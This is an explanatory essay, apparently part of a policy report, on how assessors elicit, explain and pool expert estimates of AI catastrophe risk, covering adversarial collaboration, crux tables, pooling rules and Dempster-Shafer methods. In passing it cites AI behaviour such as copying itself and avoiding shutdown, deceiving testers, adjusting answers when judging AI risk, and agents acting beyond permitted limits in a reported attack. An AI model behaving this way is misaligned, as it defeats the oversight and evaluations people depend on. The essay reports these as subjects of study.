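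This objection is serious, but the advice is hard to follow here because no assumption about the chance of catastrophe is neutral. Assuming fifty percent would justify almost any precaution, while assuming zero would justify none. A milder version of the rule, asking people only about the parts of the problem that resemble their past work, is easier to apply. A security engineer could estimate how often current agents escape from locked-down computers, and a historian of arms control could judge how well governments keep to bans. Sarma and colleagues also want AI forecasters to bring in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

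Credentials are a poor guide to accuracy within each group. In the reef study, academic titles, years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict who would be accurate. The most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended. Peers had nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, although the women who took part were, on average, more accurate and less overconfident than the men. Hemming and colleagues concluded that organisers should admit anyone who knows enough to understand the questions.

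That conclusion may not carry over fully to AI. An educated outsider can learn a good deal about starfish counts in two weeks online, but might struggle to judge whether a particular AI ability would help an attacker with a particular step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters can make such technical estimates. They also report that few people understand both the workings of AI and a risk such as bioterrorism.

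Experts who agree to take part may also differ from those who decline. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other AI experts. Only nine of their participants said they worked for leading AI companies, and only 12 for governments. Jiang and colleagues suggest recording why people decline, and describe a medical trial that chose its experts at random to reduce this problem. Sceptics may refuse to join a panel on superintelligence because they consider it silly. The panel's average estimate of the risk would then be too high, and readers could detect this only from the record of refusals.

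### Language models as stand-ins

Because suitable experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers have used language models to simulate them. Jackson and colleagues describe studies of AI-enabled cyberattacks that used simulated experts alongside human ones. Some models' risk estimates correlated closely with those of human experts or with known answers, and telling a model to act as an expert improved its output. Models are also cheap enough to consult about every branch of a large fault tree.

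Close correlation with human estimates does not show that a model's estimates are accurate. A model that exactly doubled every human estimate would correlate perfectly with the humans, yet at least one of the two estimates would be wrong every time. On superintelligence, human estimates differ so widely that it is not clear which ones a model should match. Jackson and colleagues report other research in which models favoured subjects that were common in their training data, and different models disagreed with one another. Asking one model ten times is not like consulting a panel of ten experts, because the answers would share the model's errors, just as spare copies of the missile defence program would have shared its errors.

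Asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models may detect when they are helping to assess AI and adjust their answers. Even accurate estimates might not persuade a legislature. Members can question a human witness about motives and past mistakes, and voters could reasonably object if a decision about regulating AI companies rested on an estimate from one of their products.

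Jackson and colleagues would use models only within a structured process in which human experts oversee them. An assessor could test the models by asking them and the human experts the same questions about events that have not happened yet, so that no model could have read the answers during training. This would show which of them predict the near future better, but a good score would be little evidence that a model or a person can make accurate predictions about superintelligence.

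Language models already affect expert studies in less obvious ways. Participants in the 2026 Delphi study could read AI-generated summaries of one another's comments between rounds, with the full comments below. Sarma and colleagues disclose that three language models drafted most of their report on AI forecasting, while human researchers directed them and checked the facts. A summary that left out a minority's best argument could move a panel towards the majority, so someone should compare each summary with the original comments before the experts see it.

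## Finding out why the experts disagree

Experts' disagreement about the chance of an AI catastrophe can be useful to a legislator if an assessor can explain its source. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same beliefs, know each other's probability estimates, and know each other to be rational cannot go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and adds that real people seldom start from the same beliefs. If experts still disagree after long discussion, they probably started from different beliefs or don't trust each other's reasoning, and an assessor can try to find out which.

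Experts may disagree because they mean different things by "catastrophe", in which case a shared definition will resolve the disagreement. They may have seen different evidence, such as test results that only one of them has read. They may have read the same results but expect AI to develop differently. For example, one thinks that a system caught deceiving its testers will deceive them better as it improves, while the other expects engineers to fix the fault. Or they may agree on all of this but have different values. Two people who put the risk at 1 percent can disagree about whether faster medical research is worth that risk, and further study of AI will not settle their disagreement.

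### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

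*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of 11 people, one sceptical about AI risk and the other concerned about it. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

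The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Some of this small change had little to do with the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously that spring, just after GPT-4 came out.

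Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written. Adversarial collaboration also commonly fails to convert opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had tried it said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said beliefs had not, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

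### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger question. Participants and staff proposed about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. They estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely catastrophe would be if it were.

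The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. A concerned participant with the alias Yael put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9 percent and the chance of a yes at 31.5 percent. Yael would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 30.5 percent after a yes. To be consistent, Yael would have to lower it to 19.4 percent after a no, because 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9. A sceptic called Blake started at 0.2 percent and would barely change that estimate either way.

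Yael and Blake are therefore 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and a no would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's probabilities of a yes into one figure of about 22 percent, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.6 points. On average, the best crux in the study would close the gap by about one point, mainly by reassuring Yael if nothing alarming happened.

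Rosenberg and colleagues repeated this for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement. The table gives the result for the median pair.

| Question, with an answer due by 2030 | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | Closes 5.4% |
| Will an AI be able to direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car? | Closes 2.8% |
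| Will major powers declare war on each other and stay at war for at least a year? | Closes 2.1% |
| Will developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power? | Closes 2.0% |
| Will the computing needed for the best results in a major area of AI fall 100-fold within a month? | Closes 1.4% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4 percent a year? | Closes 0.1% |
| Will the US government require testing before release? | Almost none |
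| Will most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle? | Widens 2.0% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | Widens 10.3% |

An assessor shouldn't add these percentages up. The questions overlap, and nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprises at once.

The last row shows how little each group trusted the other's authorities. If the named researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant would drop to 6 percent, but the median sceptic would not move. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Participants probably meant that a change of mind among people they trusted would be a sign of strong new evidence, not that they would simply copy their colleagues.

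Small effects were partly inevitable, because a person who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent or higher. The method also gives little weight to unlikely events, however alarming. If AI killed people in two incidents, the second worse than the first, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3 percent, more than ten times the starting figure. The question about these incidents scored poorly because sceptics thought there was only about a 0.2 percent chance of them happening by 2030. A legislature might still want a separate list of such events.

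### What the two groups still saw differently

The groups agreed about more than their main estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work. Sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned 40 percent, that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years, whether through extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. They disagreed much more about timing, with the concerned giving a 35 percent chance of such harm before 2100 and sceptics 7.6 percent. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

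They also disagreed about which side had to prove its case. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and a long list of things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to many large mammals, and thought a long list of things would have to go right for people to survive. Each side can make the other's outcome look improbable by multiplying together the probabilities of many steps. A fault tree for catastrophe starts from the sceptics' position, because it lists what must go wrong and treats survival as the default.

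Sceptics wanted demonstrations, while the experts who were concerned gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Further research on AI may not change either preference, but an assessor can at least tell a committee which conclusions depend on these preferences.

### What AI can do, and what follows from it

Karger was also a lead author of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey that separated beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about the effects of those abilities. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, ranging from a useful assistant to systems that surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. They estimated the probability of each scenario,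 then forecast economic growth and other outcomes under each.

A variance decomposition uses such answers to divide the spread in people's forecasts. For example, four economists might all expect 2 percent growth if AI progress is slow, but disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how it would affect growth.

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
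|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
| B | 20% | 7% | 3.0% |
| C | 40% | 3% | 2.4% |
| D | 40% | 7% | 4.0% |

The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.49. If all four experts gave rapid progress the same 30 percent chance but kept their own views of its effects, their forecasts would be 2.3, 3.5, 2.3 and 3.5 percent, with a variance of 0.36. If they instead shared a growth figure of 5 percent and kept their own probabilities, the variance would be 0.09. So about 73 percent of the disagreement comes from beliefs about effects and 18 percent from beliefs about progress. The rest arises because each forecast multiplies the probability of progress by its effect.

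In the real survey too, experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. They also disagreed more within each group than between groups. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 percent a year, but they considered anything from about 1 to 7 percent plausible. If these findings hold, better predictions of AI test scores would leave most of the economic dispute unresolved.

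However, the descriptions of AI stop at 2030 and the forecasts run to 2050. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different machines in 2045, and that would be counted as a disagreement about economic effects. The survey also covered growth and jobs, not catastrophe. Still, the similar pattern among the sceptical and concerned groups is suggestive. They had nearly the same expectation of powerful AI but very different ideas of what would come next.

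### Is the disagreement factual or moral?

If the experts disagreed mainly because they had different values, a legislature could negotiate instead of commissioning more forecasts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview programme. They used language models to break guests' arguments about AI into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists and recorded where the two groups' reasoning became incompatible.

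Forty percent of the underlying disagreements about existential risk were about causes, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Another 26 percent were about forecasts, 19 percent about present or past facts and 11 percent about values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Values made up 7 percent of the debate about jobs but about a third of the debate about AI companions, where guests disagreed over what counts as a real relationship.

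People often leave their values unspoken, and podcast guests spend more time explaining what AI will do than how they would vote on a bill, so a transcript may understate moral conflict. To fill in unspoken values, the models inferred more than 40 percent of the value premises from the rest of what a speaker had said. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests that the extraction was sound but is weaker evidence that the speakers would accept the values attributed to them.

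Field (2025) suggests a different explanation, that unfamiliarity with AI safety research may account for some scepticism better than fundamental disagreement does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Experts in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, while those in the second saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

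The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People may also read safety research because they are already worried. Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about technology, and their views hardly changed. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments, and their views hardly changed either. Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

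None of these studies found that the dispute about existential risk was mainly moral. But it is factual only in a broad sense, because most of it concerns causes and future events that nobody can look up. Values matter more in disagreements about what to do. Economists and the public made similar median forecasts of growth to 2030, but only 13.7 percent of economists supported a job guarantee, which was much more popular with the public. That difference may be partly factual too, since the two groups may expect a job guarantee to have different effects.

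An assessor can find out whether experts disagree about the size of the risk or about how to respond to it by asking what they would recommend if their opponents' probability were correct. An expert who puts the risk at 0.1 percent and opposes a ban on superintelligence, but would support one at 20 percent, disagrees with the ban's supporters about the size of the risk. One who would still oppose it at 20 percent has some other objection, perhaps about liberty or whether a ban would work. Large differences in probability may also matter less than they seem to. One of the sceptics in the collaboration thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance.

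### What to put in the assessment

The assessor can then give legislators a table of cruxes that shows who believes what, which observation would bear on each crux, and by what date. The table below uses median answers from the 2023 collaboration. "Risk" means the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

| Observation | Concerned group | Sceptical group | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% likely. Risk is 25% if it happens, 23% if not | 1% likely. Risk is 1% if it happens, 0.1% if not | End of 2030 |
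| Developers disable an AI that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 30% likely. Risk is 30% or 18% | 5% likely. Risk is 0.2% or 0.12% | 2030 |
| A panel chosen by the concerned group accepts a solution to alignment in principle | 5% likely. Risk is 2% or 24% | 5% likely. Risk is 0.1% either way | 2030 |
| The world economy grows more than 15 percent in one year | 43% likely. Risk is 26% or 20% | 2% likely. Risk is 0.5% or 0.1% | 2070 |

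An assessor would have to ask the questions again, because these answers predate more than three years of rapid progress. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to the first row, since the agents acted together outside their permitted limits, but it does not settle that row, which requires evaluators to conclude that AI has all three abilities. The wording also needs to be clearer about what kind of copying counts, or experts could argue about it for years. Copying a small program to a rented computer is far easier than copying a leading model to hardware that can run it.

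Participants mostly said what they would believe in a world where the event had happened, not what the event would cause, so a legislator might misread the table as a guide to policy. For example, if Congress passed strict rules on AI after a frightening accident, an expert might give a higher probability of catastrophe because of the accident while still thinking that the rules had helped.

### When cruxes don't help

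Most of these answers will come too late for a vote on the Sanders-Casar bill. Waiting for the first three rows would take until 2030, and about 95 percent of the disagreement between the median pair in the collaboration would still remain. The fourth could take until 2070 and might not help even then. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no effect. Some took it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

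People also predict their own reactions badly. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet a few lowered them substantially that same spring because policymakers were paying attention. Forecasts can also change when people spend more time on them. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two increasingly deadly AI incidents would raise the risk to 37 percent. After about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17 percent, lower than the group's starting estimate.

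An expert may also explain away a result that doesn't fit their view. A sceptic could say that METR's test was unrealistic, and a concerned researcher could say that a clean result only shows that the AI has learned to hide. Either might be right. To make this easier to notice, an assessor can publish in advance how each expert expects to react, with the exact wording of the question, and ask again when the answer is known. If the experts' views have not changed as they predicted, the assessor should record their reasons and stop describing that question as a crux.

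## Combining judgments that conflict

An assessor who knows why experts disagree still has to report what they think, and legislators will often want a single number. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. Most averaging rules give similar results when the estimates are close together, but the choice of rule can largely determine the reported number when the estimates are far apart.

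### Several answers from two estimates

The sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 collaboration began with median estimates of 0.1 percent and 25 percent for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Suppose an assessor has one expert with each view. The arithmetic mean is half their sum:

(0.001 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.1255, or about 12.6 percent

The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

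√(0.001 × 0.25) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percent

An assessor can also take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- The sceptic's odds: 0.001 / 0.999 = 0.001001
- The concerned expert's odds: 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.3333
- Their geometric mean: √(0.001001 × 0.3333) = 0.01827
- Converted back to a probability: 0.01827 / 1.01827 = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percent

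A newspaper could therefore report a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe or a one-in-56 chance, using the same two experts.

The plain geometric mean is unusable because its probabilities don't add up to 100 percent. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 1.6 percent and the chance of no catastrophe at √(0.999 × 0.75), or 86.6 percent. These total only 88 percent, although one or the other has to happen. Scaling both up to total 100 percent raises the chance of catastrophe to 1.8 percent, the same answer as the geometric mean of the odds. That leaves a choice between the arithmetic mean, which gives 12.6 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds.

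The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for cases in which one expert is right, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which one is right. Suppose one guide gives a 25 percent chance that a mushroom is deadly and another gives 0.1 percent. A walker who trusts them equally and thinks exactly one of them knows about mushrooms faces a 12.6 percent chance of dying from eating it, the mean of the two estimates.

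Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think the arithmetic mean can be justified as a fair procedure, because every expert gets a say, but not as the best use of the evidence. They prefer the geometric method when the experts all have the same information but interpret it differently.

If each expert has separate information, Dietrich and List would multiply the experts' probabilities instead of averaging them. Suppose every member of a climate panel puts the chance of some event at 90 percent, each because of different private evidence that raised a much lower starting estimate. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the panel's figure should be above 90 percent. For two experts who started from the same probability, the rule is to multiply their odds and divide by the starting odds. The result depends heavily on the starting point, as the last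 three rows show.

| Rule | Combined estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | One expert is right, and nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | Both have the same evidence |
| Multiplication | 0.03% | Separate evidence, both started at 50% |
| Multiplication | 3.2% | Separate evidence, both started at 1% |
| Multiplication | 25% | Separate evidence, both started at 0.1% |

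In the last row, the sceptic has found nothing to change the starting estimate, so only the other expert's evidence counts.

Superintelligence only partly fits each of these assumptions. Experts have read much of the same research, which favours the geometric mean of odds. But they have incompatible ideas of how AI will develop, and at most one of these can be right, which favours the arithmetic mean. Some also know confidential test results. An assessor could weight the experts by their answers to test questions, but would still have to choose a rule for combining their judgments.

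Extreme answers also affect the rules differently. If the sceptic said 0.001 percent instead of 0.1, the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 12.55 to 12.50 percent, while the geometric mean of odds would fall tenfold, to 0.18 percent. That sensitivity is desirable if the sceptic has a good reason for the lower number, but not if it comes from overconfidence or the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey where a change of format moved the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000, the geometric mean would have carried much more of that error into the combined estimate than the arithmetic mean.

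Readers of the essay replied that on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, has predicted better than averaging probabilities. This is useful evidence about ordinary forecasting questions but weaker evidence about a single catastrophe, because there is no record of how the two methods perform on such an event.

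### When new evidence arrives

Much of the theoretical case for the geometric method depends on a property called external Bayesianity. A pooling rule has this property if pooling the experts' opinions and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating each opinion and then pooling. Genest, McConway and Schervish, in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit the idea to a 1964 paper by Albert Madansky.

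Suppose evaluators publish a finding that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability, multiplies everyone's odds of a catastrophe by ten. The sceptic's estimate rises from 0.1 to 1 percent and the concerned expert's from 25 to 77 percent.

| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 39% | 59% |
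| Geometric mean of odds | 15% | 15% |

With the arithmetic mean, the timing of disclosure changes the answer by 20 percentage points. Dietrich and List warn that somebody could exploit this by choosing when to disclose information. A developer could influence an assessment's headline by releasing an alarming test result just before or just after the experts answer.

In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) doubt that every rule needs this property. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of horses. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably lost. When a newspaper reports that she won, Daniel has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should arguably count for more.

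The same reasoning can remove the gap in the table. The concerned expert considered the evaluators' finding about three times as likely as the sceptic did. If the assessor adjusts the weights in that proportion, the concerned expert gets 76 percent of the weight, and averaging the updated opinions gives 59 percent, the same as pooling first. An assessor who uses the arithmetic mean should either adjust the weights this way or ask the whole panel again, and report which method they used.

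### When experts fall into two camps

Neither expert thinks the figure is 12.6 or 1.8 percent. The median doesn't help much either. If six members of a panel say 0.1 percent and five say 25, the median is 0.1 percent. If a concerned researcher replaces one sceptic, the median becomes 25 percent. A reader could mistake a change in who was on the panel for a change in the evidence.

Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many expert studies for public policy, generally prefers to show the range of judgments without combining them. He argues in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that if experts use very different models of the science, a combined distribution may not represent anybody's judgment. He also warns against putting a combined distribution into a non-linear model, where doubling the input does not double the output.

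Suppose the two estimates were annual risks. At the average of 12.55 percent a year, the chance of getting through 20 years would be 0.8745^20, or about 7 percent. But the chance is 98 percent using the sceptic's figure and 0.3 percent using the other expert's. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the overall chance is about 49 percent.

Because fault trees multiply probabilities, averaging experts' estimates for each event can give a different result from averaging their totals. In the 2017 tree for superintelligence, averaging Bostrom's and Goertzel's positions event by event gives a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, while averaging their totals gives about 31 percent. The event-by-event method combines Bostrom's pessimism about one event with Goertzel's optimism about another, a combination neither man holds. An assessor should work out each expert's total before considering any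 average.

Splitting an outcome into parts can also change the result of geometric pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two forecasters who both give a 50 percent chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be light or heavy. Pooling their forecasts over rain and no rain leaves the chance of no rain at 50 percent, but pooling over light rain, heavy rain and no rain raises it to about 51 percent. An assessor who divided catastrophe into accidents and deliberate misuse could change the pooled chance of safety in the same way.

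Some researchers see difficulty in combining opinions as a sign that the analysis has the wrong goal. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, complained that climate analysts too often prepared cost-benefit studies as if for "a benevolent world dictator". He wanted narrower studies that suited their real audience and relied less on a combined opinion. The river-management study *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* suggests using each expert's judgments separately to see how they affect the result. If a safety rule is worth its cost even at the sceptic's estimate of 0.1 percent, a committee considering it doesn't need a pooled estimate.

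Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss keeping the whole set of estimates as the group's opinion. This meets all seven of their criteria for pooling, and no rule that produces a single number meets them all. The set here would be 0.1 and 25 percent, and printing it as "0.1 to 25 percent" would wrongly suggest that some experts were in the middle. But a set includes cranks' estimates, and an expert could deliberately widen it by submitting an extreme figure. A chart with one dot for each expert reduces both problems, because readers can see when only one person holds an extreme view.

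The case for a summary is that legislators have to act on the chart. A member has to vote yes or no, and a committee dividing money between AI safety and pandemic preparation has to compare the two risks. If the assessor provides no summary, somebody else will, as Yampolskiy did when he averaged his own score with Mollick's at the British hearing.

Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. When members of a scientific committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency translated "likely" into probabilities, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude, according to Morgan. Some of the probabilities they gave for "likely" overlapped with those they gave for "not likely".

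The arguments against combining are stronger for superintelligence, because the two camps' estimates differ by a factor of 250 and rest on different models. An assessor should put the chart first. If a committee insists on a summary, the assessor should choose the rule for combining the estimates before seeing them, since anyone who chooses it afterwards is also choosing the headline figure. Printing the result of a second rule beside the first would show readers how much the choice mattered.

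### Belief and Plausibility

An expert who gives a probability of 25 percent may have a great deal of evidence or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would still ask experts for this probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

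He begins with a six-sided die. Somebody has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and doesn't know what is on the other three.

- One face in six certainly has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, or 17 percent. Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim.
- Two faces in six certainly have no star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67 percent. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against.
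- One of the three visible faces has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, or 33 percent. This assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones.

The gap between 17 and 67 percent represents ignorance, and looking at the hidden faces would close it. If one of them had a star and the other two were blank, Belief, Plausibility and probability would all be 2/6, or 33 percent.

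For AI, Lohn would describe each expert's position with a triplet of numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). The die's triplet is 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The other measures follow from these:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I, which is the same as 1 − N
- Probability = C / (C + N)

The two camps could have the same Belief in catastrophe despite the 250-fold gap between their probabilities. Lohn gives these triplets as an example:

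| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example, the camps agree that there is hardly any evidence for a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much evidence there is against one and how much is unknown. More research into why AI might be safe would therefore do more to settle the dispute than another catastrophe scenario.

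Lohn doubts that the real groups had the same Belief, because the concerned participants' main argument was evidence for a catastrophe and the sceptics' was evidence against one. But nobody asked the participants for triplets, and an analyst cannot recover them from a single probability.

### Combining the evidence of two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine triplets, using experts who are 15 percent and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. Suppose that the rest of each expert's certainty is evidence against, with no ignorance. The triplets are then 0.15, 0.85, 0 and 0.20, 0.80, 0. Multiplying the experts' numbers covers every combination:

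- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

An assessor who uses Dempster's rule treats the contradictory 0.29 as a combination that cannot happen, so she throws it out and scales up what remains. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. No ignorance is left, so Plausibility is also 0.042. An assessor who uses Yager's rule takes the contradiction as a sign that the experts know less than they thought, so she counts the 0.29 as ignorance. Belief stays at 0.03, and Plausibility becomes 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

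Dempster's rule combines two experts' estimates of 15 and 20 percent into 4.2 percent because it treats each estimate as strong, independent evidence against a catastrophe. When neither expert leaves any probability unassigned, the rule gives the same answer as multiplying their odds from a starting point of 50 percent. If both had started from 10 percent, multiplying would give about 28 percent.

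The results also depend on what the experts meant by the remaining 85 and 80 percent. Lohn gives the example of a court witness who is 80 percent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard. The other 20 percent is not evidence that Mustard is innocent, so it counts as ignorance. Likewise, an expert who is 15 percent certain of catastrophe may have no evidence against it. Lohn also considers an analyst who treats the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, but thinks each expert is only 30 percent reliable and so assigns the other 70 percent to ignorance.

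| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

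Logarithmic pooling is another name for the geometric method. Lohn recommends it when experts have read the same articles, because Dempster's and Yager's rules would count those articles twice. A footnote in his brief says external Bayesianity means that the order of combining experts does not matter, but the standard definition concerns the order of pooling and updating. The order of combining experts does matter when an assessor pools repeatedly with equal weights. If the assessor pools A with B and then pools the result with C, C gets half the weight and A and B get a quarter each.

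### How well the proposal holds up

Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when experts disagree strongly. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to statistical software, works through a well-known case invented by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99 percent chance of meningitis and a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99 percent chance of concussion and a 1 percent chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, and the rule multiplies their probabilities (0.01 × 0.01) to give it a weight of 0.0001. It then discards the other 0.9999 as contradictory, which leaves the tumour as a certain diagnosis.

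The same could happen with AI. Suppose one expert is 99 percent sure that AI progress will stall and another is 99 percent sure that it will continue safely. If each assigns the remaining 1 percent to catastrophe, combining their judgments with the rule gives catastrophe a probability of 100 percent.

A defender could reply that if both doctors were right to rule out the other's diagnosis completely, only the tumour would be left. But if each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to ignorance, belief in a tumour falls from 100 percent to 1.5 percent. This change fixes the example, but no legislature should rely on a method whose answer can change that much because of one percentage point. Yager's rule avoids the false certainty but turns nearly all of the doctors' opinions into ignorance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*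 surveys several other rules, and an assessor would have to defend the choice of one.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give "strange and varied outcomes" and calls this an important shortcoming. He also concedes that experts have had much more practice estimating probabilities than estimating Belief and Plausibility. Triplets might still be more accurate if experts can judge the reliability of evidence more easily than the truth of a claim, as jurors sometimes can with witnesses. Nobody has shown this for AI. Checking would be hard even with many past cases, because a Belief of 5 percent and a Plausibility of 90 percent would be consistent with almost any record.

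When ignorance is high, small changes in the evidence can also greatly change the probability the formula gives. In Lohn's example, the concerned triplet has 0.0005 for catastrophe and 0.0015 against, which gives a probability of 25 percent. If the evidence for catastrophe rose by 0.001, a difference few experts could judge, the probability would rise to 50 percent.

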